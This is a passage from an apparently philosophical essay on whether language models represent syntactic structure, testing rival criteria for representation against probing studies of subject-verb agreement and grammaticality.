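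Shea also requires that the correlation hold for a single reason, to rule out coincidences. Unlike the liberal reading, Shea's account can exclude the label "blue" that coin tosses gave to two of four sentences, because nobody could predict the coin toss for a fifth sentence from a model's states, and being blue does not explain why the model chooses the right verb.

The account also helps to choose between rival contents, such as the number of the subject and the number of the first noun. If the state follows "keys" in "Near the keys the cabinet rusts", and the model writes "rust", that counts against the claim that the state represents the subject's number, because a correlation with the first noun's number explains both the model's successes and this failure. Harding points out that developers train a model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective, so it may not be clear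 which training fixed a state's function. This probably matters little for agreement, which both kinds of training reward.

On Shea's account, content can also rest on a *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. This is the natural reading for trees, since the structural probe looks for such a match. But nearly any structure corresponds to some other one, so in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams adopts a condition on which philosophers broadly agree, that the system must exploit the match in a way that explains its success. In a rat's brain, for example, certain cells are active in certain places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Several models of route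 planning propose that the brain uses this pattern to find the shortest path. The analogue for syntax would be a model that finds the subject of "rust" by looking for a noun close to it in the space the probe reveals.

Williams quotes a summary by Lee and Calder, according to which success must depend on *how closely* the two structures match. If so, the model should tend to get the verb wrong where the geometry gets the tree wrong, which one can check without intervening. The evidence so far isn't encouraging. Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe got most trees wrong for sentences like the running example, yet language models usually handle agreement in such sentences well. Either the models don't use this geometry for agreement, or the probe doesn't recover it accurately.

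Williams also points out that a match with one structure may be a by-product of a match with another. Linking each English word to the next one recovers almost half of a dependency tree, so hidden states that match word order will also partly match the tree. To support the claim about trees, a researcher would have to show that distance in the tree explains the model's behaviour better than distance in the string does. The strict reading's objection that no part of a vector is a noun phrase does not apply here, because only the relations between vectors need to match.

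### One cause for many judgements

Martin Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge is that a single state is the common cause of a family of judgements. It distinguishes Gareth Evans's two hypothetical speakers, one of whom has a separate disposition for each sentence, while the other combines states that many sentences share.

For agreement, the criterion excludes a model that has learned the right verb separately for each noun, although the liberal reading accepts such a model. It accepts any vector system in which the plural nouns share a state. Disabling the state that produces agreement with "keys" would refute the claim if agreement with "doors" survived.

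Yetman describes a related contrast between a model that uses representations and one that works like a look-up table, which can return only what is stored in it. One way to tell them apart is to test cases that the training data left out. Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. When they removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, it made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games, compared with 99.99% when no games were removed. A test of agreement could use invented nouns such as "glorps", which can't have appeared with any verb in the training data.

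A model's success with "glorps" would not show whether it represents grammatical number or only spelling. Yetman considers a system that sorts inputs into buckets by shared features, and so might translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" as *chaton* because its spelling resembles "kitten". Yetman counts the buckets as representations, which seems right, but they may represent facts about spelling. A model with one bucket for words that end in "s" would use a single state to choose verbs for "keys", "cabinets" and "glorps", but it would fail on "children" and "mice". Davies's criterion concerns whether the judgements have a common cause, so a researcher also has to choose a varied enough family of judgements.

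The criterion must also define what counts as *one* state. A sufficiently flexible alignment map can make any collection of separate dispositions look like a single variable, so the criterion, like a swap, needs a limit on the map. Trained models can also fall between Evans's two speakers. For example, the directions that Boguraev and colleagues found for filler-gap sentences carried over only partly from one construction to another. A criterion that distinguishes one cause from many must therefore specify how much sharing counts as one.

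### Is a statistical encoding enough?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models already meet five main conditions for representation: states that carry information, states that cause behaviour, reasoning that follows familiar patterns, a structure that mirrors what the states represent, and an origin in something like natural selection. They acknowledge that a powerful enough probe could compute an Othello board from the moves by itself, just as a probe that contains a parser can compute a tree, and they use interventions to address this.

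Their evidence for different conditions comes from different systems and topics. The Othello model illustrates the information condition, while studies of words for colours and directions illustrate the structure condition. That may be enough to support the general claim that language models represent something. The claim that a model represents the subject of a sentence is harder to support, because the same state would have to meet all the conditions.

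Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is more sceptical. Wu describes hidden states as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in the training text and support operations that respect those regularities. Wu accepts calling these representations in a weak sense, but holds that the kind theories of mind set out to explain must meet three further conditions. The state must be directed at some feature, later processing must respond to what the state is about and not just to its position in a statistical space, and the state must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards, not merely an observer's. Wu thinks it unclear whether language models ever acquired such states, and argues that existing theories can't explain how any system first acquires them, because those theories presuppose a system that already represents.

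For syntax, the contrast between content and statistical position is hard to apply. A plural subject is, in large part, a noun phrase that occurs in certain places and goes with certain verbs, so a state that tracked those facts perfectly would seem to respond to what a plural subject is. If Wu would still call that state a statistical encoding, whatever a swap or a test on new constructions showed, the reading would be so strict that no experiment on a model could meet it. The third mark looks more testable, since one could test whether anything inside a model registers that a sentence has gone wrong.

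### Two studies of grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 looked for roughly that kind of state. Both tested whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, a simpler question than whether they encode a tree.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and novels and corrupted them by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five adjacent words. For six decoders with one to nine billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to distinguish the originals from the corrupted versions. They chose the layer by its score on corrupted text, then tested the probe on examples written by linguists, including BLiMP's minimal pairs. This guards against the probe merely learning the benchmark, because a shuffled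 sentence is very different from an agreement error.

The table compares the probe with the models' own probabilities, corrected for sentence length. The paired score is the percentage of minimal pairs in which the grammatical sentence scores higher. The unpaired score is the same percentage when any grammatical sentence in the set can be compared with any ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 50 in every column, and the ranges cover the six models.

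| BLiMP sentences | Paired, probabilities | Paired, probe | Unpaired, probabilities | Unpaired, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75–79 | 80–88 | 58–62 | 71–79 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 79–88 | 88–97 | 60–64 | 76–86 |
| Ellipsis | 82–89 | 71–78 | 59–63 | 63–69 |

The probe's advantage over sentence probabilities was largest where the sentences also differed in other ways, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how likely the events it describes are. For ellipsis, however, the probabilities did better on pairs. The probe also did worse than the probabilities when the sentences differed only in plausibility, which suggests that it responds more to form than to meaning. The English probe worked to some degree in six other languages. A probe on about ten entries of the hidden states worked reasonably well, and a probe on ten random entries also worked,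 though less well, so the signal is spread widely.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the average last-layer state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and used the difference, θ, as the direction of grammaticality. The probe classifies a sentence with state x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. They counted a probe as successful if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points.

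Their hypothesis would fail if a direction for grammaticality did not carry over from one grammatical phenomenon to another, or if it did carry over to properties that merely tend to accompany grammaticality. They tested the first possibility by fitting probes on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and applying them to all 40. On average, 55.9% of these probes succeeded, and leaving out tests within the same phenomenon lowered the rate by only about two points. Success depended heavily on model size. At the end of the sentence, the rate was 8% for the smallest model and 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. As a check, they also fitted probes to the word just before the sentence went wrong and, as expected, found nothing.

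For the second part, they applied the grammatical probes to 26 datasets that vary in plausibility, truth, how easy the scene is to imagine, and similar properties. Only 11.2% succeeded, and 11.5% in the opposite direction, so the overlap is small but real. They then subtracted from θ what it shared with the directions for these other properties. For instance, if θ were (3, 1) and the direction for plausibility were (0, 1), this would leave (3, 0). The probes worked about as well as before. When they subtracted what θ shared with the directions for other grammatical phenomena, the probes stopped working.

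Li and Kim also separated grammaticality from probability. They fitted probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. These good controls make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but the signal for a single sentence is weak. In the five strongest models, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

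### What each reading makes of them

On the liberal reading, we knew the answer before either study, because the hidden states determine the sentence and the sentence determines whether it is grammatical. On the strict reading, neither study bears on the question, since neither looked for symbols. Limiting the probe to one direction meant the claim could turn out false, and in the smallest model it mostly did.

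Most of the models meet Harding's information criterion. Whether they use this information is untested, because neither study changed a hidden state to see what the model would do, and Li and Kim leave causal questions to future work. What counts as use is also less clear than it looks. A decoder computes the state at "rusts" after giving "rusts" its probability, so a signal there that the sentence has gone wrong cannot have affected that probability. Li and Kim's states come from the last layer, which feeds only the prediction of the next token. If the model uses these signals, it uses them to predict what follows. One could test this by pushing the state at the full stop towards "ungrammatical" and checking whether the model gives further mistakes a higher probability.

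A use of this kind would also supply the function that Shea's account requires. Li and Kim mention a proposal by Ravfogel and colleagues that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts text better if it tracks whether what it is reading is true. Careless writing may cluster in the same way, and a model that detected one error could then assign a higher probability to others. Li and Kim don't know whether ungrammatical sentences cluster in training text, but anyone can check this for the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data are public. If they don't cluster, the most natural explanation of why training would have preserved the signal fails.

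The result is suggestive on Davies's criterion, because a direction fitted on one phenomenon often works on another, as one would expect if a single state lay behind many judgements. But these are the probe's judgements, and we don't know whether disabling the direction would change any of the model's own. The direction may also be too general to count as knowledge of a rule, since it marks a sentence as bad without indicating which rule the sentence breaks. For Wu's third mark, the signal is at least a candidate for something inside the model that registers an error, but the error is in the text rather than in the model's own state, as it would be if the model misrepresented the subject.

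The studies provide the least evidence about the reading that requires structural correspondence, because a single direction gives each sentence only one number, whereas a structural correspondence would have to mirror the relations in a tree. Some linguists hold that a sentence is ungrammatical when no tree fits it, but a model might detect ungrammatical sentences by a method that doesn't involve building trees. Li and Kim suggest testing whether probes for syntactic structure fail on the sentences that their direction marks as ungrammatical.

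### The readings applied to the running sentence

The example in the table is the claim that a decoder represents "keys" as the subject of "The keys to the cabinet rust". For most readings, the test is the choice of verb, because that effect is the easiest to measure.

| Reading | What the claim requires | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Some function of the hidden states returns "keys" | Nothing |
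| Harding | A limited probe finds the subject's number, and blurring it makes "rust" and "rusts" about equally likely; if the model errs, correcting the number helps | The verb stays the same after someone blurs the number wherever probes find it |
| Yetman | The state also guides other behaviour, such as a later choice between "they" and "it" | The state affects nothing that depends on the subject, provided that we treat the conditions as necessary |
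| Shea | The state's correlation with the subject explains why the model usually gets verbs right | In "Near the keys the cabinet rusts", the state and the verb follow "keys" |
| Structural correspondence | The model finds the subject through a geometry that mirrors the tree | The verb stays right when the geometry is wrong, and moving "rust" closer to "cabinet" changes nothing |
| Evans and Davies | One state sets the verb for "keys", "children" and "glorps" | Disabling the state that works for "keys" leaves the other nouns unaffected |
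| Wu | Later processing responds to what the state is about, and the model can register that the state is wrong | Unclear, unless one specifies how content differs from statistical position |
| Strict | A separate symbol for the subject inside a symbol for the sentence | The fact that the model computes with vectors, whatever it has learned |
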